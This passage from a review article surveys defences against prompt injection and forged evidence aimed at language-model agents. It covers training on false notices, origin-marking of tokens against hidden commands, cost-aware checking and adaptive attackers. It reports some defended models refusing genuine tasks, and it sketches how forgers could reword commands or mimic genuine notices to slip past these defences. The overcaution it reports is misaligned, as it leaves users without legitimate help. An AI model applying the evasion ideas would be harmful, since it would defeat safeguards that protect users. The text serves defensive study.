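Kanaan and colleagues trained two models to refuse false notices and still act on genuine ones. The training set had 249 of each. They then tested the models on the 204 real-world attacks from fact-checking archives and scam text messages, along with 203 genuine requests:

| Model | Credibility rating first? | Harmful actions, before and after training | Genuine tasks completed, before and after |
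|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 77.5%, 27.3% | 97.5%, 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 92.2%, 70.9% | 97.5%, 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 86.8%, 15.5% | 97.5%, 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 93.6%, 43.8% | 97.5%, 99.0% |

Unlike the warning, training improved discernment, raising d' by more than 1 in every row. More practice at the task doesn't explain this, because models trained for the same length of time on only genuine notices took the harmful action in 97–99% of cases.

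The rating step made the trained models more cautious. With it, Gemma refused many more attacks but also failed to complete 16% of genuine tasks, compared with 1% without it. The rows without the rating step are the better guide to normal use. Llama's protection without the step is uncertain because its results varied widely across three training runs. Compared with the models trained only on genuine notices, the 95% interval extends from 62 points fewer harmful actions to 8 points more.

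The models used the same set of tools in training and testing, and Kanaan and colleagues didn't check whether the training had damaged other abilities. A useful next test would give the trained models an unfamiliar tool and genuine messages that sound urgent.

### Marking where each word came from

All these models still received information about sources only through the text itself. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) gave the model this information separately. The software that assembles the prompt labels each token (a word or part of a word) with one of four origins: the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's input together with other trusted content, or untrusted outside content.

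A language model turns each token into a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues add a second list that encodes the token's origin. They also change attention, the calculation that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token:

attention score = match between token i and earlier token j + B(origin of i, origin of j)

B is a table of adjustments that training refines. The adjustments start near zero for most pairs of origins and strongly negative where the model's output or the user's text would draw on untrusted content. The model converts scores to weights with an exponential, so an adjustment of −5 would cut an untrusted token's weight relative to unadjusted tokens by more than 99%. A web page labelled as a system message still gets this penalty because its author can't change the origin that the software assigned.

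The tests measured how often hidden commands succeeded, rather than false evidence. On four test sets, commands succeeded against an unprotected Llama 3 8B in 17–33% of cases, and against the protected version in at most 0.7%. Setting B to zero after training raised the rate to 68–90%, so the protection depended heavily on the adjustment. Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks whose wording was optimised using full knowledge of the model's internal workings. One such attack succeeded 51% of the time without protection and 1.4% with it.

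These results depend on the software marking the right text as untrusted. In the training examples, and in the test set built the same way, Zhang and colleagues inserted a command into a document and marked only the command as untrusted, leaving the rest of the document in the trusted category. An ordinary application has no information about which sentence of a web page an attacker wrote, and if it did, it could delete the sentence instead of marking it.

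The application can instead mark the whole page as untrusted, but the model also loses the facts on it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate outside content as strongly as it suppresses commands. Their test of ordinary usefulness didn't measure this loss, because it used general requests with no outside documents.

Marking where text came from can't show whether a source is honest. A real Reuters report and a forged one both arrive through the search tool, so both get the same mark. Treating everything with that mark as untrusted means discounting the real report too, while treating it as trusted lets the forgery influence the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing outside documents into trusted and untrusted groups, but something outside the model would have to do the sorting, such as a list of approved publishers matched to verified web addresses.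 Origin marking could then stop a forger from rewriting the result of that check, but it couldn't correct an error in the list or a false statement by an approved publisher.

### Paying for a check

A checking tool adds evidence that the text lacks, but only if the model uses it. Claude Opus 5 made good use of Bronder's tool, which was free and always accurate. Real checks take time or money, so a model also has to judge when one is worthwhile. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this in simulations where models worked with partners who sometimes failed. The prompts stated the chances of failure and the price of every action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

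A check was worth buying only if it reduced expected later costs by more than its fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a check that cost 0.30 but reduced expected later costs by only 0.046.

In 74 scenarios, the models could pay to test one of two partners before work began. A test was worth buying in 42 of them:

| Model | Bought a test when none was worthwhile (of 32) | Bought no test when one was worthwhile (of 42) |
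|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |

The seven models together ran an unnecessary test in 48% of the cases where testing would waste money, but skipped only 7% of the useful tests. They occasionally made other errors, such as testing the wrong partner. More than half of the unnecessary tests (61 of 108) would have been worthless even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. For an adviser facing forgeries, needless checking is usually safer than skipping a useful check, but it could make the adviser too slow or expensive to use.

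The models checked less well when the prompt didn't present checking as a separate purchase. In seven kinds of task, Chu and Huang compared two ways to learn about a partner, which were buying an audit and giving the partner work whose result would be informative. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit all seven times and never assigned work in the informative way. This may help explain why agents on the *ScamWorld* websites rarely visited an "about" or reviews page before paying, since nobody had offered them that visit as a check.

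Knowing how reliable a partner is doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In 24 other scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities for the partners' current condition, calculated with Bayes' rule. GPT-6 Luna corrected four earlier mistakes and made three new ones. Qwen completed 20 scenarios without error, up from 12, but most of its improved decisions came from steps where one of the two runs had an unusable answer.

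These partners failed with fixed probabilities, unlike a forger, who could learn which claims an adviser leaves unchecked and concentrate on those.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

The next table gives one result for each defence. The measures differ, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable between rows.

| Defence and model | Acceptance of forged or false items | Acceptance of genuine or correct items | Could the attacker adapt? |
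|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical checklist, GPT 5.4 | Weight fell from 0.48 to 0.26 | Weight fell from 0.58 to 0.54 | No |
| Rule for revising answers, Llama 3.3 70B | Fell from 97% to 11% | Fell from 99% to 38% | No |
| Misinformation warning, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Fell from 29% to 7% | Fell from 89% to 48% | No |
| Training against repetition, Gemma 3 4B | Effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points | Preference for a government agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points | No |
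| Training on false notices, Gemma 2 9B, no rating | Fell from 94% to 44% | Rose from 98% to 99% | No |
| Origin marking, Llama 3 8B | Optimised commands fell from 51% to 1.4% | Not measured for outside facts | Yes, by rewording commands |
| Paid checks, seven models | Not measured | Not measured | No attacker |

An attacker who knew about the first five defences could respond in obvious ways. A forger facing the checklist could report a confidence interval of a plausible width. A user facing the revision rule could supply a specific but flawed argument, which the model is supposed to consider under that rule. A forger might get past the training against repetition by rewording a repeated table, and could write a false notice in the style of a genuine one. Lu and Zhang's filter for machine-written news mostly failed once the attacker adapted in a similar way.

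Even the attackers who adapted to origin marking were trying to make the model obey a command. They didn't try to get a false report classified as trusted, which would be the natural next step for someone forging a source. To test that, researchers would have to let attackers see the sorting rules, try repeatedly and publish their own pages, and also run genuine pages through the same rules.
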